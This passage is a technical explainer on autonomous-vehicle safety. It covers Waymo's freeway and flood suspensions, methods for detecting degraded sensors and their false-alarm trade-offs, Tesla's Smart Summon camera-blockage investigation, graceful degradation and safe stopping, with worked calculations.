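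When neither the map nor the car can reliably identify a dangerous stretch of road, the company has to avoid a wider area. Waymo suspended service in whole cities to avoid some flooded streets, and on every freeway to avoid some closed lanes. This removes a lot of service. Freeway rides had been available in five of its operating areas, and the main loss is access to airports. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called airport trips "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock", as quoted in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He also welcomed the firmer approach. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) noted that longer routes on ordinary streets could change the cost of a ride compared with Uber or Lyft. Waymo still makes over half a million trips a week on surface streets.

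### Waymo's crash record

Whether these restrictions reduce harm overall depends partly on how safe the cars are the rest of the time. According to Potter, Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over the miles its cars have driven without a human at the wheel. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reported that in June Waymo's website listed 92% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians.

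These comparisons are Waymo's own, but other evidence is consistent with them. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found in its own analysis of federal data that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. The number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because the company put more cars on the road. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California in 2026 up to 19 November. That figure doesn't account for the miles each company drove or show who caused the crashes, so it mostly reflects the size of Waymo's fleet.

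Waymo pauses service in some of the worst storms, when many people still drive. These pauses make its passengers safer, but comparisons of how well the software and humans drive should exclude the same storms from the human figures and cover the same kinds of road.

A system can perform well on average and still have a serious weakness in rare conditions, as the earlier arithmetic on exposure showed. Work zones make up a small part of all driving, and driving through one counts as a crash only if the car hits something. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 autumn incursions, but with so few events, the true collision rate could still be as high as 24% per incursion (the upper limit at 95% confidence, if the incursions are independent). The DMV was therefore right not to treat the lack of injuries as evidence that the incursions were harmless, especially with road workers on foot in the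 closed lanes.

Waymo's safety record is a reason not to keep the ban longer than necessary. If its cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways outside work zones, passengers who switch to a human driver face more risk. The published averages don't show whether Waymo is safer there, because they combine freeways with city streets, where it has driven for much longer.

### Deciding when to reopen

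In California, Waymo must now show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV will then review the corrections and decide whether freeway driving can resume. This is stricter than the process in the spring, when Waymo lifted its own restrictions twice, first after changing its procedures and then after updating its software, and cars entered closed lanes again both times. The order doesn't apply outside California, so Waymo still largely decides whether to return to freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

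A quiet period after reopening is poor evidence that a fix works. The autumn series began on 1 October, about two months after public freeway rides had restarted. Waymo should count the closures its cars meet rather than the miles they drive, since a car can cover a long distance without meeting a closure. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closed zones they meet, Waymo would need about 3,000 consecutive encounters without an incursion. Specialists behind the wheel can gather these encounters safely, but every intervention to keep the car out must count as a failure.

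Replaying the 24 known incursions in simulation with the new software is a sensible first check, but passing it would show only that Waymo had fixed those cases. The tests should also include closures marked in different ways, because cars that had become better at handling cones still drove into lanes closed by patrol cars and construction vehicles. The problem extends beyond roadworks. NHTSA is investigating whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix.

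In a similar test for flooding, Waymo would have to show that a car stops before deep water on a fast road when no alert is in force and the map shows nothing unusual, the conditions in Atlanta. Until then, its flood protection depends on pausing early, which will sometimes mean suspending service across a whole city for a storm that causes no flooding.

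## Detecting that the sensors see poorly

Degradation detection uses a car's own sensor data to check whether the car can still perceive its surroundings well enough to drive. This check is needed because weather feeds and maps cannot show that a lorry has just thrown slush onto the camera, or that the sun has come out from behind a building. If the check raises an alarm, the car should slow down, switch off a feature or hand over to the driver.

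Two rates describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of bad moments it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good moments it flags. Neither rate is informative alone. For example, a detector that always raises the alarm has a detection rate of 100%. Researchers often combine the two in a figure called AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad moment a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

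| Method | Input | Calculation | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-quality and blockage classifiers | One camera image | A network trained on labelled dirt, blur and weather | Type, severity and sometimes location of the problem | Problems missing from the training data |
| Visibility estimation | Camera image and distances | How fast contrast fades with distance | Visibility in metres | Dirt, glare, and scenes with nothing to measure |
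| Cross-checks between sensors | Lists of objects from each sensor | Comparison of objects near the car's path | Agreement or disagreement | Objects that every sensor misses |
| The network's own uncertainty | Detection scores or internal signals | Confidence, disagreement between networks, or patterns linked to past misses | Estimated chance of an error | Confident mistakes |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Image or internal signals | Distance from the training data | Novelty score | Failures in ordinary-looking scenes |

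Different faults need different detection methods. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends cross-checks for sensors that have slipped out of alignment and separate health indicators for bad weather and failing hardware. For software faults that leave frames missing, empty or out of date, it recommends simple timestamp checks. It also provides 94 simulated faults for camera, lidar and radar data, so developers can measure how often and how quickly a detector catches each one.

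### Blocked lenses and poor images

A blockage classifier looks for dirt in the camera image itself. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, trained networks to label every pixel as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. They used 5,000 images from real soiled cameras, the public part of the WoodScape dataset from the car-parts supplier Valeo. Their best network labelled 94.0% of pixels correctly. An earlier Valeo method, which labels small tiles, reached 87.4%. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Valeo used its full set of 76,448 images.

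The dataset's images come in runs of seven or eight from the same scene, and the original split put images from the same run into both the training and test sets, which can inflate the score. Beránek and colleagues made a new split that keeps each run together. They also found clear labelling errors in 685 images and inconsistent labels in about 1,375, but they did not clean the test set, so some of these errors may affect the 94.0% score. About 61% of the dataset's pixels show some soiling, far more than in normal driving, so the score is weak evidence of how often the network would raise a false alarm on a clean lens.

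Real images rarely come with a measurement of how degraded they are, so many developers simulate the degradation. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), for example, adds artificial dirt to real driving images at three levels of severity and makes the dirt more prominent in bright areas.

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a monitor entirely on simulated degradation. It takes a single camera image and estimates the severity, from 0 to 1, of twelve problems, including fog, glare, motion blur and lens blockage. It then combines them into a health score:

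H = (1 − s₁)^w₁ × (1 − s₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^w₁₂

Each s is the severity of a problem, and each w is a weight for how dangerous that problem is. The camera is healthy if H is at least 0.9, degraded from 0.6 up to 0.9, and critical below 0.6. Lens blockage has a weight of 1.84, so a severity of 0.3 gives an H of 0.52, which is critical. Fog has a weight of 1.30, so the same severity gives 0.63, which is degraded. Because the formula multiplies the terms, mild problems can together make the camera critical. Fog at a severity of 0.2 gives 0.75 and rain at 0.2 gives 0.78, but together they give 0.59.

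On simulated images, the predicted score differed from the correct one by 0.064 on average. However, Aher calculated the correct score with the same formula and hand-picked weights, so the result shows that the network can recover the simulator's settings, but not that a score of 0.6 marks the point where driving becomes dangerous.

A second experiment tested whether the monitor warns before an object detector fails. Aher increased the severity of each problem in steps and defined failure as a 20% drop in the detector's average precision. Seven of the twelve problems made the detector fail, and in all seven the monitor's score fell below 0.8 first. The average lead was 0.47 on the severity scale, ranging from 0.1 for motion blur to 0.9 for image compression. Three standard measures of image quality and the detector's own confidence gave no warning before the detector failed.

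Much of that lead comes from a strict threshold. Under the formula, fog alone lowers the score below 0.8 at a severity of only 0.16. The monitor also warned about the five problems that never made the detector fail, so these warnings were false alarms for that detector. One of the five was glare, a serious problem on real roads, so the simulated glare may have been too mild.

Aher also tested the monitor, without retraining it, on DAWN, a set of real images of bad weather. It recognised fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2% (the average of the per-class accuracies). That is good for a network trained only on simulated problems, but Aher gives no false-alarm rate for clear roads, and DAWN has no measured health scores to compare with. The monitor took 2.27 milliseconds per image on a high-end desktop graphics card.

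### Estimating visibility

A limit in metres is easier to write into an ODD than a health score. Software can estimate visibility from the way fog reduces contrast with distance. If two similar objects at distances d₁ and d₂ have contrasts C₁ and C₂ in the image, the density of the fog, β, and the visibility, V, are:

β = ln(C₁/C₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

V = ln(1/c) / β

Here c is the contrast at which an object counts as invisible. Suppose a lane marking 10 metres away has a contrast of 0.60 with the road, and one 30 metres away has 0.40. Then β is 0.020 per metre. *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset of simulated fog, sets c at 5%, which gives a visibility of 148 metres. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) sets it at 2%, which gives 193 metres. An ODD limit of 150 metres would exclude this fog at the 5% threshold but allow it at 2%, so the limit has to include the threshold.

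The estimate is also sensitive to small errors. If wear has reduced the far marking's contrast by a tenth, to 0.36, the 5% estimate drops from 148 to 117 metres. Averaging over many objects and frames helps. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) uses stereo cameras, whose two views also supply the distances.

A neural network can instead estimate visibility from the general look of one image. *AIR-VIEW* (2025), which deals with visibility for pilots, cites a comparison of well-known networks in which the best was right only 52% of the time. The task should be easier for cars, because pilots often need to see 10 miles or more. But both methods measure only the air between the camera and what it can see, so neither can measure a fog bank beyond the next bend.

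### Comparing one sensor with another

If the camera reports a pedestrian and the lidar does not, one of them is wrong. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system of the same name, from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, that checks for such conflicts. The software first calculates a zone around the car from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. It discards every object outside the zone, because sensors with different ranges and fields of view would otherwise disagree constantly. It then matches the remaining objects by class, distance and size, and raises an alarm if the differences exceed limits set in a hazard analysis.

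The monitor was tested in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3, using a picture of a car stuck to a box. The camera software classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar software did not identify a vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop. Stopping was reasonable because the box was in the way, but an emergency stop for every disagreement between the camera and lidar would be dangerous in fast traffic.

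The design calls for a majority vote among several perception models, so that the software can ignore an output that differs from the others. The test car had only two models, so a vote could not show which one was wrong when their outputs differed. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise notes that disagreement between a camera and a radar shows that something is abnormal but not always which sensor is responsible. It suggests also checking whether each sensor's data are consistent with its data from a moment earlier.

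A cross-check cannot detect an object that both sensors miss. In the earlier fog example, a camera misses 50 of 100 pedestrians and a radar independently misses 10. The radar finds 45 of the 50 that the camera missed, and each of these produces an alarm. Both sensors miss the other 5, so the monitor reports agreement. If the second sensor were a lidar that missed the same 50 pedestrians as the camera, the cross-check would never raise an alarm.

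The car-park test used real sensors, but the objects were staged and there was no bad weather. It produced no figures for detection rate, false-alarm rate or computing delay, and it did not include the planned switch to a simpler backup perception system. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier test by the same group, with a model car in a laboratory, which was also purely qualitative. The tests show that the monitor can run on a car, but not that it would work well enough in traffic.

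### The network's own uncertainty

Low confidence scores might seem a free warning, but a pedestrian that the detector misses completely has no score at all.

Bad weather can distort the confidence scores of the objects that the detector does report. Researchers measure the mismatch between confidence and correctness with the expected calibration error. They group detections by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share that are correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If 100 detections have a confidence of 0.9 but only 70 are correct, and 300 have a confidence of 0.5 and 150 are correct, the error is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.05. In tests on real bad weather, Mahin and colleagues found the smallest mismatch in detectors of the widely used YOLO family. The calibration error doesn't count objects that the detector misses, so a detector with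 an error of zero could still miss half the pedestrians.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can be very overconfident. Fauzan and Surya added synthetic fog to 1,000 everyday photographs and asked five small models to identify an object in a marked box. With visibility below 2 metres, four of the models were only guessing, but their average confidence was between 0.68 and 0.84. The models did much better when they could answer that the image was too unclear to decide, choosing that answer more often at about the visibility where their accuracy collapsed.

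Another approach is to run several networks and measure how much they disagree. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, tested this with five detectors and a stop sign, mostly in simulation. For each frame, the algorithm takes each detector's probability for the sign, replaces any value below 0.20 with zero, and calculates the mean and standard deviation. To pass, the mean must reach 0.75 before the car is within its stopping distance of the sign (25.55 metres at 30 mph on a dry road) and must not fall below 0.75 after that. If four detectors give 0.9 and one misses the sign, the test fails because the mean is only 0.72, and the standard deviation is large, at 0.36.

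If all five detectors miss the sign, however, they agree perfectly and the standard deviation is zero. The mean is also zero, which is normal on an ordinary road because most frames contain no stop sign. The researchers knew this was a failure only because they had put a sign there. The five networks had also been trained on the same photographs, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a lidar detector's internal signals for signs of errors. It calculates five simple statistics for each channel of those signals, such as the mean and the maximum, and feeds those from the last four frames to a small network. The network learned from frames in which the detector had missed at least one road user in the area ahead of the car. The data came from real drives in the nuScenes dataset, without added degradation.

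The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.704 on 6,019 test frames, against 0.686 for a version that used only one frame. The detector's own confidence scored 0.436, which is worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because busy scenes contain more objects to miss and more that the detector finds with high confidence. The monitor's network took 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and computing the statistics took less than a millisecond more on a graphics card. But when set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, the monitor also flagged 75.9% of the frames without one. They present it as a supplement to other evidence, and these results support that conclusion.

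### Inputs unlike the training data

Software can also check whether an image resembles the detector's training images. The KNN method represents each image as a list of numbers taken from inside the detector and measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training image. A large distance means the scene is unfamiliar. ViM finds the main directions in which the training images vary and measures how much of a new image lies outside them. GRAM records the range of correlations between the detector's channels during training and flags values outside that range.

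*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether these methods can predict that a detector will miss a person. Each method rejected images it classified as unsafe, with a threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The researchers then measured what share of the people in the remaining images the detector had found.

| Method | Everyday photographs | Rain, snow and fog |
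|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| GRAM | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| KNN | 65.1% | 68.3% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Monitor trained on the detector's failures | 84.5% | 71.4% |

The three novelty methods barely helped. A detector can easily miss a small or half-hidden person in an ordinary scene, yet may have no trouble with an unusual one. Zimmermann and colleagues built a monitor that compares the detector's internal signals with those of a large general-purpose vision network. It did much better because it was trained on examples of missed people, but most of its advantage disappeared in bad weather, when it is most needed. Running the second network also takes considerable computing time, which they did not measure.

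Novelty detection is more useful when the whole signal changes. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) tested a detector on a lidar driven through dense smoke. The detector reconstructs the lidar data from patterns it learned in normal conditions, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction error stays high or the latest lidar measurement is too old. In one smoke test, the growing error set off the alarm. In a tunnel, the lidar stopped delivering fresh data, and the age check raised the alarm. After either alarm, the system switched to navigating by radar.

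The Connected Dependability Cage has a novelty monitor too. In the car park, it flagged a person lying on the ground, a posture missing from its training data, and the car stopped. After retraining on the recording, the monitor classified the scene as familiar and the perception software recognised the person. This shows that the recording and retraining work, but a test with a different person in a different place would have been more convincing.

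### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose visibility is poor in 1% of the minutes a car drives. A detector catches 95% of those minutes and wrongly flags 2% of the others. In 10,000 minutes of driving:

| | Poor visibility | Good visibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Alarms | 95 | 198 | 293 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms, or 32%, are true. The driver gets a false alarm about once every 50 minutes and may soon start to ignore all the alarms. To make half the alarms true, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to just under 1%.

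The share of alarms that are true depends as much on the climate as on the detector. Where visibility is poor 20% of the time, 92% of the same detector's alarms would be true. A test set in which half the images show bad weather therefore makes a detector look much more trustworthy than it will be on the road.

The monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues does worse than this example. The detector missed something in 15.25% of the test frames, so an alarm raised on a random frame would be true about 15% of the time. At the 95% setting, only 18% of the monitor's alarms would be true, which is hardly better.

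Requiring two alarms in a row would greatly reduce false alarms if errors in successive checks were independent. In the example, the detection rate would fall to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 0.04%, so 96% of alarms would be true. In practice, a shadow or reflection that causes an error in one check usually causes one in the next, so the gain is smaller. Waiting for a second alarm also takes time.

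### Lead time

An alarm is useful only if it comes early enough for the car to respond. For example, a car approaching a fog bank at 60 mph might be able to perceive only 50 metres ahead once inside. With the half-second delay and braking rate used earlier, it needs 73 metres to stop from 60 mph, but only 50 metres from 48 mph. To slow gently to 48 mph before entering the fog, at 2 metres per second squared, it must start braking at least 2.6 seconds beforehand.

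Suppose one detector catches 99% of fog banks but raises the alarm only half a second before the car enters, while another catches 90% but raises it 4 seconds ahead. With the first, the car enters every fog bank too fast, because even hard braking would take 0.9 seconds to slow it to 48 mph. With the second, it enters only 10 out of 100 too fast, so the less accurate detector is clearly better here. An early alarm also lets the car respond gently, which makes false alarms less harmful, because easing off for a few seconds is much safer than braking hard when there is no fog.

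Computing time hardly matters compared with the time spent confirming an alarm. At 60 mph, a car travels 6 centimetres in the 2.27 milliseconds that Aher's monitor needs, but 13 metres if the software takes half a second to confirm.

Earlier warnings tend to be less reliable because they rest on less evidence. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) measured this for a different task, detecting hidden approaching vehicles by sound. An existing method warned 2.29 seconds ahead on average, with 350 false alarms per hour. A stricter method warned 1.69 seconds ahead, with 107 false alarms per hour, and detected 88% of the vehicles. The software's AUROC was 0.70 over the whole approach but 0.92 in the final second. The false-alarm figures are rough because they come from about six minutes of recordings without a hazard.

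Few studies of degradation detection measure lead time in seconds. Aher's average lead of 0.47 is a step on a severity scale, and its value in seconds depends on how quickly conditions change. For fog the lead was 0.5. If fog thickens from nothing to the maximum over 10 seconds, that gives 5 seconds, enough to slow down gently. Lens blockage had the same lead, but mud that covers a lens in a tenth of a second leaves only 0.05 seconds. Yatbaz and colleagues also tried to predict misses, and one version of their monitor had nearly the same AUROC for a frame 1.5 seconds ahead (0.687) as for the current frame (0.692). This looks promising, though the monitor may partly be detecting misses that have already begun, since an object that the detector misses now will often still be missed 1.5 seconds later.

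### Tesla's Smart Summon and the snow-covered cameras

Actually Smart Summon lets a Tesla owner use a phone to make the car drive a short distance through a car park with nobody inside. The feature is a level 2 system, so the user has to supervise the car. On 6 January 2025, NHTSA opened investigation PE24033 into crashes involving the feature, covering an estimated 2,585,000 cars.

The closing summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), lists 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes. Drivers reported 17 to the agency, and Tesla reported the other 142. Nobody was hurt, and almost all the crashes caused only minor damage. The cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring cars and short bollards, typically early in a session, when the app did not give the user a full view around the car.

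In two of the crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras. The software did not detect the blockage, and the cars kept driving across snowy car parks and hit parked, empty vehicles. The phone app showed both users the obstructed camera view, but neither stopped the car, so the human supervision that level 2 relies on also failed.

Tesla sent six software updates to all the affected cars in 2025:

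| Date | Updates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | 2 | Detect blocked cameras better |
| 20 and 30 January | 2 | Overlook fewer cameras blocked by snow or condensation |
| 6 February | 1 | React better to moving gates, with a more detailed model of occupied space |
| 20 November | 1 | Add object detections from a separate neural network |

The first two updates came nine days after the investigation opened. Tesla then identified further requirements for checking camera visibility, which suggests that the first versions still failed to detect some blockages. NHTSA does not give the detection rate before or after any of the updates.

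The agency closed the investigation on 3 April 2026 because incidents were minor and rare, occurring in a fraction of 1% of millions of sessions, but it said that closing the investigation did not rule out a defect. The low rate is reassuring about the feature as a whole, but not about blockage detection, because most sessions presumably took place with clean cameras. If only 2,000 sessions had started with snow over the lens, two crashes would be a rate of one per 1,000 such sessions. To show that the updates solved the problem, Tesla would need to count the sessions with blocked cameras and how many of those blockages the software detected.

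Tesla can tolerate many false alarms in this feature, since a refused session only means that the owner has to walk to the car. The trade-off is harder for Full Self-Driving at motorway speed, where a false alarm interrupts the drive but a missed one can be fatal. NHTSA is investigating that system's visibility check separately.

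## Driving on with less, and stopping safely

Engineers plan for graceful degradation, in which the car slows down and turns off features in steps when monitoring software detects that the sensors are working poorly. The car stops only when it cannot continue safely. An immediate stop is often the wrong response because fog may clear within a minute, and a stationary car on a motorway is itself a hazard.

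### The ladder of responses

| Response | When it helps | What must still work | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger gap to the vehicle ahead | Detection is slower or less steady than usual | Tracking of the vehicle ahead | Other drivers cut into the gap |
| Lower speed | The car detects obstacles later than usual | An estimate of the detection range | Faster traffic comes up from behind |
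| No lane changes | A side or rear sensor is poor | The forward view and the lane position | The car may miss its exit |
| Remaining sensors only | One kind of sensor is useless | Other sensors that cover the same area | No backup if another sensor fails |
| Pulling over | The car cannot perceive enough to finish the trip | A view to the side, and somewhere to stop | The car may cross lanes with impaired sensors |
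| Stopping in lane | The car cannot reach a safer place | Brakes, and ideally steering | The car becomes an obstacle |

A car can combine these steps or skip some, and the camera health score described earlier is one way to choose among them. Aher suggests that a "degraded" camera could prompt a larger following distance, less authority for the software or a check against other sensors. A "critical" camera could prompt a warning, a takeover request or a stop.

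The right response depends on the cause as well as the score. Aher notes that a score of 0.5 in moderate fog requires a different response from the same score when something blocks part of the lens. Slowing down helps in fog because the car then needs less distance to stop. It helps much less with mud on the lens, which can hide a pedestrian at any distance, so the car needs another sensor that covers the same area.

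Aslam and colleagues build their steps into the perception software. The first step is the majority vote among neural networks described earlier. If the scene contains objects unlike the training data, the car switches to a simpler program without machine learning, which groups lidar points into clusters and classifies them by shape, treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. The last step is to stop the car. The simpler program should handle some objects that the networks misjudge, but it depends on lidar, so it would not help much in dense fog. A person lying on the ground, the unfamiliar object in the group's car-park test, also doesn't closely match an upright cylinder.

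Ferreira and Fallahi cite two related studies. Jiang and colleagues (2024) used a lane-keeping system to connect ODD monitoring with reduced functions. Aniculăesei and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a controlled transfer of responsibility for decisions and control when automated driving reaches its limits.

The number of steps a car can use depends on its hardware. Ferreira and Fallahi modelled a generic level 4 car, using invented values for what each sensor contributes. For each of five kinds of sensing fault, the car either had to keep driving in a reduced mode or only had to stop, which gives 32 combinations. The reference design met the safety requirements in four of them. In all four, the car was allowed to stop after a failure of its cameras, lidars or radars. The exact count depends on the invented values, but cars in general need more working equipment to keep driving than to stop.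 Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to prefer stopping, especially if they leave out the costs of towing and lost trips, as this cost model does.

### Avoiding flicker between modes

In patchy fog, a health score can stay near a threshold for minutes. Aher's monitor was off by 0.064 on average, so if the true score is 0.61 and the threshold is 0.60, the estimate may cross the threshold several times a second. A car that changed mode each time would brake and accelerate repeatedly, and drivers behind it could not predict what it would do.

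The usual remedy is hysteresis, using different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode. For example, the car might slow down when the score falls below 0.60 and speed up only after the score has stayed above 0.75 for ten seconds. The gap between the thresholds should exceed the typical error of the estimate. The ten-second wait applies only to speeding up, because slowing down too late can cause a crash, while ten extra seconds at 54 km/h instead of 80 km/h lengthen the trip by about three seconds.

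### The speed limit set by sight

A car should be able to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects an obstacle. If d is this detection range, v the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration, then:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance the car covers before it brakes, and the second is the braking distance. Solving for v gives the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time:

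v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

If a vehicle brakes at 5 metres per second squared (m/s²) after a delay of 0.5 seconds, it can stop within a range of 60 metres from about 22 m/s, or 80 km/h. With a range of 30 metres, the permitted speed is 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. Halving the range cuts the permitted speed by only about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

The earlier examples assumed harder braking, at 6 m/s². The lower figure of 5 m/s² leaves some margin, as a car should when choosing its speed in advance. It is also a threshold in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the rules for automated lane keeping, under which a collision counts as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid it.

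The table shows how the limit changes on slippery roads, assuming 3 m/s² for a wet road with worn tyres and 2 m/s² for packed snow.

| Detection range | Dry road | Wet road, worn tyres | Packed snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 105 km/h | 83 km/h | 68 km/h |
| 60 m | 80 km/h | 63 km/h | 52 km/h |
| 30 m | 54 km/h | 43 km/h | 36 km/h |
| 15 m | 36 km/h | 29 km/h | 25 km/h |

Using the dry-road column on a wet road can be fatal. A car travelling at the dry-road limit of 80 km/h that detects a stopped vehicle 60 metres ahead will hit it at about 50 km/h if the road is wet.

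The same problem arises if developers limit how hard the software may brake, as in ISO's example of a car that keeps driving on radar when the sun blinds its camera. If they cap braking at 3 m/s², the car should also slow from 80 to 63 km/h.

The detection range also depends on the object. A car in fog might detect a lorry at 80 metres but a pedestrian in dark clothing at only 30. If pedestrians could be on the road, the car's speed should be based on the shorter range. The formula assumes a stationary obstacle. On a narrow road where an oncoming car may be in the same lane, each car has to stop within about half the detection range.

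Under Regulation 157, the system selects a "maximum operational speed" according to what its sensors can do in the current conditions, though the regulation does not prescribe this formula. The system must check its detection range continuously, and the range must allow for wear over the car's lifetime. At the regulation's upper limit of 130 km/h, the formula requires a range of almost 150 metres.

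The gap to a moving vehicle ahead can be much shorter, because that vehicle also needs distance to stop. If both brake equally hard, the gap only has to cover the delay before the second one reacts. Regulation 157 requires a gap of at least 1.6 seconds above 60 km/h, as Alms and colleagues explain in a paper for the SUMO User Conference on traffic simulation. That is 36 metres at 80 km/h. If poor images delay the detection of braking by half a second, the car should add half a second, or 11 metres, to the gap.

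### Slowing without being hit from behind

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h enters fog and has to slow to 54 km/h. Another driver is following one second (28 metres) behind and can brake at 5 m/s².

| How hard the car brakes | Distance it needs | Gap left if the driver behind reacts in 1.5 s | Gap left if the driver behind reacts in 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 55 m | 9 m | None: a collision |
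| 2 m/s² | 137 m | 24 m | 13 m |

Gentle braking is safer for the driver behind, who can make up for a late reaction by braking harder than the car ahead. But the car needs 82 metres more to stop, so the alarm must come early.

### Where to stop

When the car cannot continue, it performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that simply stopping does not necessarily reduce risk to an acceptable level, and argues that a manoeuvre planned without analysing the surroundings should not be called minimal-risk.

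According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop, especially on a motorway, where the difference in speed between moving traffic and a car stopped in a lane is greatest. If the car stops in the lane after a fault, a remote operator should check whether it can still drive to the shoulder. Moving it is also risky, since a faulty car could swerve into the next lane and stop somewhere worse.

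A rough calculation shows when driving on to a shoulder may be safer than stopping in the lane. Suppose the next safe shoulder is 500 metres away and 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane at 100 km/h. If the car stops in the lane for 20 minutes, about 333 vehicles approach it. If one driver in 10,000 fails to react, the chance of a collision is about 3.3%. If the car instead drives to the shoulder at 54 km/h, the trip takes 33 seconds and about four vehicles catch up with it. At the same failure rate, the chance of a collision is about 0.04%. Driving on is therefore safer unless the impaired sensors add more than about a 3% chance of an equally serious crash over those 500 metres. On a quiet city street, fewer and slower vehicles approach, so the case for driving on is weaker.

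According to Ferreira and Fallahi, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the car stops both affect safety after a fault.

*Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) simulated a faulty car leaving its lane to park, braking either before or after it left the lane. Braking after leaving the lane opened a smaller gap in the traffic, which the vehicles behind closed sooner, and put lower sideways loads on the car. However, the sensors must be able to confirm that the space beside the lane is free.

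*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, because the best stopping place depends on what has failed. A car with one dirty camera might drive to a car park, while a car that has lost its forward view might have to stop at once.

### What the rules require

Under Regulation 157, the car must perform the manoeuvre if the driver does not respond to a takeover request. It also performs the manoeuvre after a severe failure, but a single failed sensor counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation. The potential stopping areas listed in the regulation include the emergency lane, the hard shoulder, the slowest lane and the car's own lane, so a car that stops in its own lane can still have completed the manoeuvre.

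The international standard is also most developed for the simplest stops. In standard 23793-1, ISO (2024) classifies the manoeuvres for levels 3 to 5 and sets minimum requirements and tests for two of them, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. The standard does not cover how the car detects a failure and decides to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes. ISO registered a second part, on stopping on the shoulder, as a project in August 2024.

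The UN's newer rules for automated driving more accurately call the result of the stop a "mitigated risk condition". A May 2026 amendment, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026), gives a deceleration of 4 m/s² for this fallback. At that rate, a car travelling at 100 km/h takes seven seconds and 96 metres to stop.

The drafts required manufacturers to report when a car failed to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC). They did not require a report if the car stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other road users on the way, according to an SAE note listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026). The drafters amended the fallback requirements before the June adoption, so the final text may differ. If the gap remains, regulators could miss incidents like those in San Francisco and Wuhan, where cars stopped but blocked the road.

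### Remote assistance and the San Francisco power cut

Robotaxi companies employ remote staff to help when a car's software cannot determine with confidence how to proceed. Waymo's staff respond to requests from the software, which continues to drive. In teleoperation, by contrast, a person steers and brakes remotely. The system designed by Aslam and colleagues includes a control centre that can change a car's driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive it remotely or send someone to the scene.

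Remote operators can often interpret an odd situation better than the software, but they see it through the same sensors. If fog hides a pedestrian from the camera, the operator cannot see the pedestrian either. The images also arrive late. With a transmission delay of 0.2 seconds, a car travelling at 54 km/h is 3 metres further on than the latest image shows.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). However, the requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the street for a response.

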